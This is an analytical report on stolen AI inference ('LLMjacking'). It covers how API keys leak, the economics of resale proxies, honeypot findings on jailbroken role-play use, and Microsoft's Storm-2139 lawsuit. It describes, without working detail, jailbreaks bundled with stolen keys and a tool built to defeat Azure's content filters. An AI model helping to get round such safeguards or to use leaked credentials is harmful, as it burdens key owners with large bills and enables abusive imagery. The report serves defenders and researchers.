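# Stolen AI inference: how access to language models is stolen and resold, and what the market shows about misuse

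## How access to AI models is sold, metered and stolen

Stolen AI inference is the use of a commercial AI model through an account or server that belongs to someone else, who gets the bill. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer. Some thieves use the access themselves, while others resell it, usually far below the official price, to people who want a capable model cheaply or without their own name on the account.

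Stealing access to AI models is usually called LLMjacking. The security firm Sysdig documented the practice in 2024 and coined the word by analogy with cryptojacking, the covert use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Its definition covers exposed servers as well as stolen credentials. By late 2026, charges had exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and totals had reached as much as $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. These figures come from Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), as quoted in Muncaster (2026), *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. The Google Cloud report draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in finance, retail, technology and transport.

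### What providers sell

Providers meter inference in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. They set separate prices for the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model writes back (output). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the list price of the company's top public model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A question with three pages of background might come to 2,000 tokens, and a reply of a few paragraphs to 500. That exchange would cost 1.6 cents for input and 2 cents for output, or 3.6 cents in all.

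So theft becomes expensive only through volume, which software makes easy. In one of Mandiant's cases, thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). That is over 17 calls a second, and at 3.6 cents each they would cost $18,000. The real cost could be much higher or lower, because calls vary enormously in size and providers discount text that they have recently processed. On Fable 5.2, such "cached" input costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal rate. If a program resends 100,000 tokens of history with each step, those tokens cost 80 cents per step at the normal rate and 2 cents if cached. Because a count of requests alone isn't enough to work out a loss, the better measure is list-price value, which is what the provider would officially charge for the same use.

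Customers buy access in four main ways:

- **By API key.** A developer opens an account and receives a secret string, the API key, which software sends along with every request. The account pays for whatever the key is used for.
- **Through a cloud platform.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from several developers inside their clouds, and the charges land on the same bill as storage and servers. Prices tend to match. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison page, lists OpenAI's model at $8 and $40 whether the customer goes to OpenAI, Amazon or Microsoft, with a tenth more for some US-based versions.
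- **By subscription.** A person or firm pays a flat fee. Gizmodo's *How Much Does It Really Cost to Use Claude Fable* put OpenAI's Pro plan at $200 a month and its Business plan at $30 per user in June 2026. Plans carry usage limits, so a stolen subscription has a ceiling that a stolen key may lack.
- **Through free allowances.** Providers give away some use as free tiers, trials and promotional credits, and a separate trade has grown up around repackaging them.

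### One request, from key to bill

A customer might ask a travel company's booking app, which uses a language model, for a quiet hotel near the station. The company's software adds its own instructions and sends the text to the model's provider with the company's API key. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider typically handles such a request. The provider's server checks that the key is valid, finds the account it belongs to, and checks that account's permissions and remaining quota. If the request passes these checks, the server sends the text to the model, returns the answer and records the use against the account, and the travel company pays for it later.

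The provider does not establish who sent the request at any point along that path. It checks the key, and a copied key is identical to the original. According to *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in AWS's catalogue of attack techniques, a thief's calls appear in the customer's activity log as the same model-invocation events that the customer's own calls produce. The log classes these calls as read-only because they change nothing in the account, so an administrator who filters for changes will miss them. Prompts are recorded only if someone has switched on a separate log, and thieves who start using models in an account that had no AI applications seldom switch it on.

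That leaves unusual behaviour as the signal to look for. Amazon's detection service looks for anomalies, and a sudden burst of model calls stands out in an account that normally spends $180 a month but could pass unnoticed in one that spends $50,000 a day. Hou and colleagues describe a related gap with free accounts, where each request can pass authentication even though the combined use exceeds the limit for one person.

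Billing data also gives poor warning of theft because it arrives late. CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* recounts the case of a solo developer who received a budget alert at $40 and revoked every key within ten minutes, but Google's billing display ran about 30 hours behind and the final charge was $15,400. A small Japanese company noticed roughly $44,000 of unauthorised use and paused the service the same day, but charges kept accumulating until late the next day and reached about $128,000. CloudSEK took these stories from public forums, so they are the victims' own accounts, but both describe the delay.

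The same billing path makes resale simple. A reverse proxy is software that takes users' requests and forwards them with credentials the users never see. Many legitimate companies run one. A criminal reseller puts stolen keys in it. When a buyer sends a request, the proxy attaches a key and the provider charges the victim. A service that pools many stolen credentials and sells access to them is a resale gateway, which Google calls an "LLM Mixer". If a provider blocks one key, the gateway can switch to another without any action by the buyer. "Relay" is a broader term for any unofficial reseller of model access, whether its supply is bought, free, shared or stolen. A buyer may have no way to tell which.

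A stolen key does not by itself remove a model's refusals. To get past them, a user also needs a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Some sellers bundle stolen keys with jailbreaks.

### Where the stolen access comes from

**Public code** is the most visible source. Programmers paste keys into their software and publish it on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's DOGE leaked a key for the AI company xAI this way, Krebs on Security reported. GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, up 81% in a year (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). About 113,000 of them were keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

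That headline number is too high to serve as an estimate of stolen inference. "AI services" includes search tools and other software built around models, and keys for those leaked five times faster than keys for the main model companies. GitGuardian also added many AI-specific detectors during the year, so some of the growth may come from more thorough searching. A leaked key may also no longer work. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) makes this objection to the firm's figures for the previous year, calling them a vendor measurement and "not a census". GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 (about 9%) were valid, which gives a rough idea of how many leaked keys work.

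Exposed keys that work often keep working for years. Of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% were still valid in January 2026. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned 10 million websites and found 1,748 credentials for 14 services, including cloud and payment companies. These often stayed exposed for months or years. Neither figure is specific to AI, and most of the keys may never have been abused. An owner whose key is running up charges of thousands of dollars a day has a strong reason to investigate.

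**Web pages and mobile apps** became a source of stolen keys partly because Google changed what some published keys could access. For over a decade, it told developers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to publish. Then it launched Gemini, its family of AI models, and keys published on that advice also worked for Gemini if anyone had enabled it in the same project. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon found 2,863 live keys of this kind in a public archive of web pages from November 2025.

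Apps have the same problem, since anyone can download and unpack them. CloudSEK tested the 10,000 most-installed Android apps and found 32 keys in 22 apps that gave access to Gemini. The security firm Quokka found over 35,000 Google keys across 250,000 Android apps, according to SecurityWeek, but not every key was shown to give access to Gemini. Google has since been closing this source. It began refusing unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026 and planned to stop accepting the old type of key for Gemini altogether by September, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026).

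An app can give away access to a model without exposing a key if the developer's server forwards requests from strangers. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models. Only 11 exposed credentials for an outside model service, but the researchers could get around at least one restriction on use, such as a limit on free questions, in 127 of them. Their automated tool then obtained unrestricted use of the model in 120 of 2,950 apps.

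**Malware** that copies passwords and keys from infected machines yields fresher credentials. In late 2025, a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages that programmers install. GitGuardian analysed data stolen from 6,943 machines, about 59% of which were automated build servers, and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. The secrets were of every kind. GitHub tokens were the most common among the valid ones, and such a token may give access to private code that contains more keys.

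**Hijacked cloud accounts** let thieves steal model access even from companies that aren't AI customers. In the incidents Mandiant investigated, attackers got in with stolen credentials, some from public GitHub repositories, or by taking over a logged-in session. Sugue reports that in several incidents they then switched on model services the victim had never used. AWS adds that some thieves request a higher quota once inside. It is hard to judge how common this is, because companies that call in Mandiant probably have larger losses than most.

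**Model servers left open** require no credential. Some organisations run models on their own machines without setting a password. These are often open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers set up to watch for thieves, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Because the targets were decoys, these figures indicate thieves' interest, not how much they steal. The owner of a real open server loses computing capacity, but faces a token bill only if the server passes requests on to a paid model.

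### What a stolen credential earns

A simple formula connects the victim's bill to the reseller's income:

*R* = *s* × min(*B*, *r* × *T*)

*R* is the revenue from one credential. The rate of use, *r*, is the list-price value that the thief and any customers draw from it per day. *T* is the credential lifetime, the number of days between the theft and the moment the provider stops accepting the credential. The Japanese case shows why that moment matters more than when the owner notices the theft. Multiplying *r* by *T* gives the total draw if nothing else intervenes. *B* is the spend cap, the limit at which the provider stops serving the account, so an email alert does not count. Where there is no cap, *B* is in effect unlimited. The "min" takes the smaller of the two amounts. *s* is the share of list price that the reseller collects, so someone who sells $100 worth of use for $10 has an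 *s* of 0.1.

Suppose a key supports $500 of use a day and the reseller collects a tenth of list price.

| Situation | *r* × *T* | *B* | Charged to the victim | Reseller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked after ten days, no cap | $5,000 | none | $5,000 | $500 |
| Blocked after ten days, $2,000 cap | $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Blocked after two days, $2,000 cap | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $100 |

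In the last row the cap has no effect, because the block comes first. The reseller's profit is *R* minus the cost of obtaining the credential and of finding and serving customers. If the credential cost $50 and finding and serving customers cost $100, the reseller makes $350 in the first situation, makes $50 in the second, and loses $50 in the third.

The same analysis applies, at least in part, to real cases. CloudSEK describes a three-person team in Mexico whose stolen key ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, so *r* is about $41,000 a day and *T* is two days. The thief's earnings are unknown. In a case described by Mandiant, a gateway ran up almost $1 million in model costs on one company's account while selling unlimited access for about $60 a month. To collect even 5% of that million, the gateway would have needed about 833 monthly subscriptions, each drawing an average of $1,200 of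 use. With flat-rate pricing, *s* also falls as customers use more, so the thief's income can be modest even when the victim's bill is large.

The formula leaves out thieves who use the access themselves instead of selling it. They earn no revenue, but they save what they would otherwise have paid for the same work. That saving may be the full list price, or close to nothing if they would never have bought the access.

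## Role-play services running on leaked cloud keys, 2024-2025

In May 2024, Sysdig reported the first publicly documented case of LLMjacking. Attackers had broken into a web server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied cloud credentials from it. With these, they entered the owner's cloud environment and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

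Sysdig also found the script that the attackers used to check credentials for ten services, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure, Google's Vertex AI and the voice company ElevenLabs. The script checked what each credential could reach, its quota and, where possible, whether the account logged prompts. It did this without sending real questions to any model.

The evidence that the attackers meant to sell access was indirect. Their script referred to an open-source reverse proxy, and requests with that proxy's signature appeared during the attack. Sysdig did not observe a sale and mentioned extracting training data as another possible motive. Resale now looks much more likely, because researchers later found proxies of the same type with a price list.

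Sysdig's report is best known for its estimate that such an attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. The calculation is short:

500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

The first number was the default quota for Claude 2 in one AWS region. The price is the midpoint between Claude 2's input price ($0.008 per 1,000 tokens) and its output price ($0.024). So the estimate assumes that thieves use the whole quota around the clock in four regions at once, and that the model writes as much text as it reads. If nearly all the tokens were input, the same traffic would cost about $23,000. Sysdig has since described the figure as a modelled worst case, so it isn't a bill that a victim received.

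Real bills later reached that order of magnitude. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that thieves spent $600,000 of credits in three weeks using a key stolen from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That averages about $28,600 a day.

### Permiso's leaked key

In early 2024 it was still unclear what the thieves wanted the models for. The cloud security firm Permiso first saw someone misuse Bedrock at a client that February, and several similar cases followed, almost all of them starting with a key exposed on GitHub. None of these clients had switched on the log that records prompts and answers. Permiso therefore set up a honeypot account with the log on and published its key on GitHub, copying its clients' mistake. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* gives the sequence of events:

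| Date (2024) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Permiso publishes the key. Within minutes, strangers try to use it on Bedrock. AWS detects the exposed key and emails a warning. |
| 25 June to 6 August | Actors from 12 different networks keep trying to use Bedrock. |
| 1 August | AWS detects the exposure again and places the key under a quarantine policy, which does not cover Bedrock. |
| 5 August | One actor's use of the models jumps into the thousands of calls. |
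| 6 August | AWS blocks the account from further use of Bedrock, about 35 hours after the surge began and 42 days after the first misuse. |
| 2 October | AWS adds Bedrock to the quarantine policy. |

During the surge, Permiso logged more than 75,000 successful calls in two days. Almost all were sexual role-play, in which a user chats with the model as if it were a fictional character. The operator had added common jailbreaks to the prompts. A "small percentage" of the conversations involved the sexual exploitation of children. Permiso published no count, but 1% of 75,000 calls would be 750.

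Permiso told Krebs on Security (2024) that the experiment produced an AWS bill of $3,500, most of it from those calls. That is a little under 5 cents per call. Over the 35 hours of heavy use, it comes to $100 an hour, or $2,400 a day, which is roughly a nineteenth of Sysdig's worst case. A single busy chat service therefore used far less than a cloud account could supply.

The 40 quiet days before the surge are harder to explain. The formula for a reseller's revenue in the previous section treats the rate of use, *r*, as constant over the credential's lifetime, but here it was close to zero for those 40 days and then about $2,400 a day. Perhaps the early visitors only tested the key, and it took time to reach someone with customers, but Permiso's log doesn't show whether that happened. Because the surge came so late, a quarantine covering Bedrock on 1 August would have prevented nearly the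 whole bill, which is one reason to expect quick revocation to help a lot.

AWS told Krebs on Security that Permiso's researchers had "deliberately disregarded security best practices" and chosen not to act on its warnings. This is a fair objection to treating 42 days as a normal credential lifetime, since an owner who revoked the key after the first email would have lost almost nothing. But Permiso was testing what happens when an owner misses the email. In that case, AWS's restrictions blocked the creation of new users and servers but left the models accessible.

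Ian Ahl, Permiso's head of threat research, described the business to Krebs on Security: "Bad guy hosts a chat service, and subscribers pay them money". Because the key is stolen, the operator doesn't pay for the subscribers' prompts.

Permiso never identified the operator. It suspected a connection to Chub AI, a site where people create and share role-play characters, because almost every character name it looked up from the logs also appeared there. Chub denied any involvement. It said that it ran its own models on its own infrastructure, and that its characters turn up everywhere because it is the largest open collection of them, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. Ahl conceded to SC Media that the match was "hard to count as hard evidence". Anyone can copy a public character into any chat program, so shared names seem to be weak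 evidence of who paid for the model.

Chub's own business does show that people pay for this kind of chat. Subscriptions started at $5 a month, its homepage appealed to users "Banned from OpenAI", and its founder told Fortune that the site had brought in more than $1 million in annualised revenue.

### What Sysdig found in the prompts

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) reports similar findings from a second set of logs, which covers more than 85,000 requests that thieves sent to Bedrock over several months. About 95% of the content was role-play, most of it adult. Thieves sent 61,000 of the requests within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July, together 89% of the total. Sysdig also reported a tenfold rise in requests during July, but bursts this large can produce such a rise even if the number of thieves stays the same.

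English made up 80% of the prompts and Korean 10%, with Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese making up the rest. It is unclear which prompts these percentages cover. Sysdig gives them just after explaining that, because so much of the content was role-play, it "filtered the results to work with around 4,800 prompts". Since 5% of 85,000 is 4,250, the 4,800 may be roughly what remained after Sysdig removed the role-play. If so, the percentages cover only the small share of prompts that were not role-play, and the languages of the role-players are unknown.

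One of those other uses was a student's final project. The prompts, written in Russian, concerned a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Names in the prompts let Sysdig place the writer at a university in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig believes the student reached Claude through a bot hosted outside the country, which passed the prompts on using stolen credentials. Sysdig calls the student an attacker, but someone using such a bot might not know where its access came from.

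Other users asked Claude to help with a puzzle or to read text in images, mainly adult ones. One user had a model write a program that would generate text from Claude 3 Opus in bulk, restart after each refusal and save the results in a folder labelled as uncurated raw output. That looks more like assembling a dataset than chatting, though Sysdig doesn't draw that conclusion.

### Why the logs give a skewed sample

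Researchers could read these prompts only because they had switched on prompt logging, and many thieves avoided accounts where it was on. The reverse proxy that Sysdig found in its first case does not use AWS keys with logging enabled, and its documentation gives "privacy" as the reason. Permiso found that this was the proxy's default setting. "At least some of these guys will totally ignore those accounts", Ahl told Krebs on Security. Sysdig also saw thieves turn logging off themselves.

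The surviving prompts therefore come from people who didn't check whether prompt logging was on, or didn't care. Operators who take more trouble to hide are missing from the logs, so there is no way to tell whether they were also running role-play services or doing something worse. Because some thieves check for logging, account holders who switch it on may keep them away, although logging doesn't block access.

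Counting calls creates a separate distortion. Nearly all of Permiso's 75,000 prompts came from a single IP address in Moldova, so the honeypot mostly recorded one service. Role-play also generates a call for every message, while someone who wants a phishing email may need only a few. If one role-play service made 75,000 calls and nine thieves with other purposes made 100 each, role-play would account for 99% of the calls but only a tenth of the thieves. Sysdig's 95% is likewise a reasonable guide to how the stolen tokens in those accounts were used, but a poor guide to how many people stole access for a given purpose.

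Permiso's bait key may also have attracted only some kinds of criminals. It was in a public GitHub file, where anyone scanning for keys would find it, and it worked only on AWS. Criminals who buy fresher credentials from malware operators might never have tried it.

Online communities provide some evidence, independent of prompt logs, for the importance of role-play. Sysdig found communities on the message board 4chan and the chat platform Discord that shared proxies for adult content and character chat. SillyTavern, a popular interface for such chats, comes without a model, so its users must supply their own credentials or connect to somebody's proxy. According to Sysdig, the credentials behind these proxies include paid accounts, free trials and stolen keys. We can't calculate role-play's share of use from these communities, but they confirm that enough role-players wanted cheap access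 to support sellers.

### What a $30 pass bought

One of those sellers left its usage statistics publicly visible. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. Its counters reset at each restart. When Sysdig captured them, about 4.6 days after the last restart, the proxy had handled 132,651 prompts and 2.213 billion tokens.

The proxy valued this use at $21,868 by charging every token at the input price. Since output costs more, that is too low. Sysdig's alternative was to charge every token at the average of the input and output prices, which gives $49,596. Everything else follows from dividing these two totals:

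| | All tokens at the input price | All tokens at the average price |
|---|---|---|
| List-price value of the use | $21,868 | $49,596 |
| Value per prompt | $0.16 | $0.37 |
| Prompts at which a $30 pass pays for itself | 182 | 81 |
| Value per day | $4,777 | $10,833 |
| Subscribers needed to match the bill | 4,777 | 10,833 |

The last two rows contain the same numbers because a $30 pass for 30 days brings in a dollar a day. Selling 729 passes would bring in enough to pay the $21,868 bill, but not the further costs that would accrue during the more than 25 days left on those passes.

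The lower valuation is probably much closer to the truth. The average prompt used about 16,700 tokens. A model keeps no memory between calls, so a role-play program typically sends the character's description and much of the conversation again with every message. Averaging the input and output prices would be right only if half the tokens were output, which would require replies of more than 8,000 tokens, far longer than a normal chat reply. If replies averaged 500 tokens, output would be 3% of the total. Assuming the same proportion for every model, the value comes to about $23,500, or 18 cents a prompt.

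At the input price, the pass was cheaper than paying official prices for a subscriber who sent more than about six messages a day. Keen role-players would send that many within minutes. This comparison assumes they would otherwise have paid for the same models, but many might have chosen a cheaper one.

The proxy's number of subscribers is unknown, but we can make a rough guess from its statistics, which showed 18 active users at the moment of the snapshot. The proxy handled a prompt every three seconds on average, so if 18 was typical, each active user sent one every 54 seconds, a believable pace for chat. An average of 18 users online around the clock adds up to 432 hours of use a day. If each subscriber spent one to two hours a day on the service, there were between 216 and 432 subscribers.

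If that guess is right, the operator took in $216 to $432 a day and ran up at least $4,777 in charges. The share of list price that the reseller collected, *s* in the earlier formula, was between 4.5% and 9%. For a dollar a day, each subscriber got $11 to $22 worth of use. An operator paying official prices would have gone bankrupt quickly, so the pass made sense only with keys that cost next to nothing. The guess is based on data from a single moment and assumes that every user paid, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

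The bill also fell on very few accounts. The snapshot listed 32 OpenAI keys belonging to 13 organisations, two Google keys, one Azure key and one AWS key. Claude models reached through AWS accounted for two-thirds of the tokens and 82% of the value at input prices. If the one listed AWS key had carried all of that traffic, its owner would have lost about $3,900 a day, but other AWS keys may have worked earlier in the period and then dropped off the list.

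Sysdig found more than 20 such proxies. Their operators added new models quickly. One added support for DeepSeek-R1 the day after its release in January 2025, and another already held 55 DeepSeek keys. Customers could switch to the best or cheapest model without changing supplier.

### Role-play services in 2026

The market has changed since these cases. The models are obsolete, AWS has closed the gap in its quarantine policy, and much of the reporting now covers larger gateways, such as the one in Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. The 2024 percentages can't be applied to those gateways, because their customers may want quite different things.

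More recent honeypots have found little role-play, which is unsurprising given their design. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Over 84 days between June and September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 IP addresses. Nearly four-fifths were requests for information about the server or its models. Of the 56,063 requests to use a model, more than half were simple sums, and most of the rest were other short tests, such as repeating a number or reversing a string of letters.

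The decoys had no model behind them, so they couldn't hold a conversation, though the more elaborate version could do arithmetic and repeat a phrase. Someone looking for a model to run a chat service would have noticed within a message or two and left. The closest thing to role-play was five attempts to create a custom model called Drakonchik, with long instructions in English and Russian for a fantasy setting. Permiso's honeypot, by contrast, gave thieves a working Claude model, which they used until AWS intervened.

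Role-play services also run without stolen keys. An entry in the AI Incident Database describes 117 exposed servers that ran open-weight models and let anyone read their prompts. Most showed only a default test question or nothing. The three with by far the longest prompts, and so the most likely to be in regular use, were chatbots for elaborate erotic role-play. An operator with suitable hardware can serve such customers without a provider's key, and no provider can cut the service off. Stolen access still appeals to operators who want a stronger model than they can run themselves, or who don't want to pay for the hardware.

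## Storm-2139: Microsoft's lawsuit over resold image generation

Neither Permiso nor Sysdig identified the people who ran the role-play services they found. Microsoft, however, has named four alleged members of a group it calls Storm-2139 and accuses of selling access to image generation. It sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and named the four in February 2025. Almost everything public about the case comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff, and there is no report of a court deciding whether its accusations are true.

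### From one stolen key to a lawsuit

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team found that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon turned up on an anonymous message board, according to a Microsoft feature from May 2025. The keys worked on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Some belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

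The misuse went on for weeks after that discovery. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) dates the fraud from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, or 53 days. According to the complaint, use of the stolen credentials would have continued if Microsoft had not invalidated and replaced them. Since Microsoft revoked the first key it found, the service probably lasted this long by switching from key to key.

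Microsoft has been more definite in its public statements than in court about where the keys came from. The statements describe customers who had left keys exposed on public websites. In the complaint, Microsoft's lawyers write that they don't know exactly how the defendants obtained all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site for trading data from security breaches.

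Microsoft sued on 19 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The papers stayed sealed until 10 January 2025, and by then the court had let Microsoft seize a website that the group allegedly relied on. The February complaint named four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. They went by Fiz, Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri online.

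Microsoft counted two more people among the suppliers, one in Illinois and one who appears to live in Austria. It dropped its claims against the Illinois resident because a civil case could interfere with a criminal one, but kept the right to refile them. It also said it had identified a person in Florida, whom it did not name because of the same concern.

### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into three kinds of participant. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often with several levels of service and payment. Users made the images.

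These roles overlap. Microsoft lists Fiz as a provider in its chart of the group, but says in its complaint that he controlled the code for the image-making program, which sounds like a creator's job. In the complaint, Microsoft treats all six alleged suppliers as a single class. Among these suppliers, Drago and Asakuri allegedly had versions of the software that worked with several companies' models, and cg-dot allegedly had one built for Google's cloud.

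The software had two main parts. A program called de3u gave users a simple screen for typing a description and choosing image settings, so they didn't have to write code. A reverse proxy passed each request to Azure using a stolen key, saved the finished image on a rented Amazon server in Virginia, and sent the result back to the user.

According to Microsoft, de3u was also designed to defeat Azure's safeguards. Azure screens users' prompts and the resulting images, and it normally rewrites image requests to make them safer. De3u allegedly tried to prevent this rewriting and told users when the filter had rejected a request. Microsoft argues that this feedback helped the group learn how to get around the filter. The system could also replace Content Credentials, the hidden data that mark a file as AI-made, with its own data.

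Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images. Many were sexual images of celebrities, made without their consent, and others were misogynistic, violent or hateful. The company kept the images and prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading them. This protects the victims but prevents outsiders from checking how many images fell into each category.

Microsoft's February 2025 complaint lists seven users of the tools but accuses only four of making prohibited images. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly got into Microsoft's systems but "did not appear" to make anything that broke its rules. Microsoft's May 2025 feature gave a higher number, saying the complaint accused ten people of using the tools to make prohibited images.

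### The legal claims

Microsoft's seven claims concern the break-in, the tools, the trademark and the harm to its business, and none depends on the images being sexual.

| Claim | Microsoft's argument | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal anti-hacking law) | They entered its computers without permission and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year | Everyone except cg-dot |
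| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA): circumvention | They got past the technical controls on its copyrighted software | Everyone except cg-dot |
| DMCA: trafficking | They supplied tools made for that purpose | The five remaining suppliers |
| Lanham Act (trademark law) | They made or spread images whose hidden data contained Microsoft's trademark | Suppliers except cg-dot, and the four users accused of making prohibited images |
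| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | They worked together as an enterprise that repeatedly committed fraud | The five suppliers and the same four users |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) | They burdened its computers and damaged its goodwill | Everyone except cg-dot |
| Tortious interference (disrupting someone's contracts) | They drained the accounts of its paying customers | Everyone except cg-dot |

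The defendants column shows that Microsoft's legal theory relies little on what the defendants generated. The three users who apparently made nothing prohibited still face the hacking claim, because using a stolen key is enough to support it. Cg-dot does not face it, presumably because his version of the proxy was for Google's cloud. Microsoft accuses him of supplying tools and belonging to the enterprise.

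The least obvious claims are the copyright claims under the DMCA, a law usually associated with the digital locks on films and e-books. Microsoft argues that its cloud software, including the software that runs its filters, is a copyrighted work and that the system for checking keys is the lock. A defendant could answer that opening a lock with a working key doesn't count as bypassing it. That answer would be weaker against the separate allegation that the group evaded the content filters.

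As an alternative to proving its actual losses, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 per violation and alleges at least 2,500 violations under each DMCA claim. For 2,500 violations, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. In the complaint, Microsoft says only that the stolen service was worth more than $5,000, a figure chosen to meet a legal threshold. Without figures for total use or the group's income, we can't calculate what share of list price the sellers collected.

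The trademark claim rests on Content Credentials that remained in the images, but Microsoft also accuses the group of being able to remove them. An image without the credentials would not support the claim. Tech Edition (2025) reported that Microsoft traced the operation partly with tools that read such provenance data.

To win its racketeering claim, which would allow triple damages, Microsoft has to show that the defendants formed an enterprise. The complaint describes shared tools and a common purpose, but the only personal tie it alleges is that at least two defendants are "known associates of one another". Criminals who use the same public software aren't necessarily partners. Microsoft was still investigating when it filed, so it may have found stronger evidence later.

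### Why Microsoft used a civil suit

Filing a civil suit let Microsoft act before it knew the names of the people involved. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that, early in the case, a temporary restraining order allowed the company to take over the website's domain and redirect the traffic to its own servers for analysis. The court also granted expedited discovery, meaning early access to evidence, and Microsoft had evidence preserved at places that hosted the group's infrastructure. Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, hoped to learn how the services made money (Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*).

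A seizure order can also work without the defendants' cooperation, because the companies that run domain names can carry it out. The organisations that manage .org and .net addresses are based in Reston, Virginia, and the group allegedly used one address of each type. Microsoft cited this and the image server, which was also in Virginia, to argue that a Virginia court could hear a case against people living in Iran or Vietnam.

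The court has less power over the defendants themselves. A civil court can't send them to prison, and collecting damages from someone in Iran would be very difficult. Microsoft therefore said it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities.

### How participants reacted

Microsoft reports that after the seizure and the unsealing of the case, people in the group's online channels immediately began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were. Someone posted a link to what they believed was Fiz's LinkedIn profile. Others published the names, personal details and in some cases photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

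Some suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. The day after the papers became public, someone emailed them to look for "drago", who was allegedly using and selling Azure access. Another email pointed them to a chat server where Azure keys were supposedly for sale and to a proxy with more than 3,500 users. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* gives the advertised price as over $100 but not what that bought or for how long, so it can't be compared with the $30 monthly pass in the previous section.

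The second writer also claimed that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything." If that was true, the case may have combined people who shared tools for free with a separate group that sold access. Microsoft didn't make that distinction in its complaint. The writer may have been a suspect or a rival trying to shift the blame, so the tip deserves little trust on its own. But free sharing of proxies was common in the role-play communities that Sysdig studied, so the claim is plausible.

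Microsoft credits this infighting with helping it to name defendants, so the suit clearly produced information. The reaction is less convincing as evidence of the "powerful deterrent impact" that Microsoft also claimed. The messages show that participants were worried about being identified, but worried participants may either stop or switch to a new alias and a more private channel. Microsoft hasn't published a count of stolen-key use before and after the seizure.

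### What has happened since

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a trial, a default judgment or an arrest in the Storm-2139 case. A default judgment, which is a win for the plaintiff when the defendants never respond, would be unsurprising here. The same court granted Microsoft one, with a permanent injunction, in a 2019 suit against two unnamed defendants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021). The court may have made rulings in the present case that nobody reported, and criminal investigations can stay secret for years.

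A further hint comes from Microsoft's own record of its cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which includes operations up to June 2026. It lists arrests in Nigeria after one other case and prison sentences in Egypt after another, but its entry on this group, under the name "FizzDogg", mentions no arrests or prison sentences. The entry says Microsoft cut off the group's revenue and "curtailed" its ability to misuse AI, again without numbers.

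Since the suit began, a new law against sexual deepfakes has allowed prosecutors to bring criminal cases over such images. In May 2026, federal prosecutors used it to charge two men with creating nude images and videos of female celebrities with AI (Offenhartz (2026), in *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*). The men have no known link to Storm-2139. Prosecutors using that law can focus on the images themselves, whereas Microsoft had to base its case on keys, software and trademarks.

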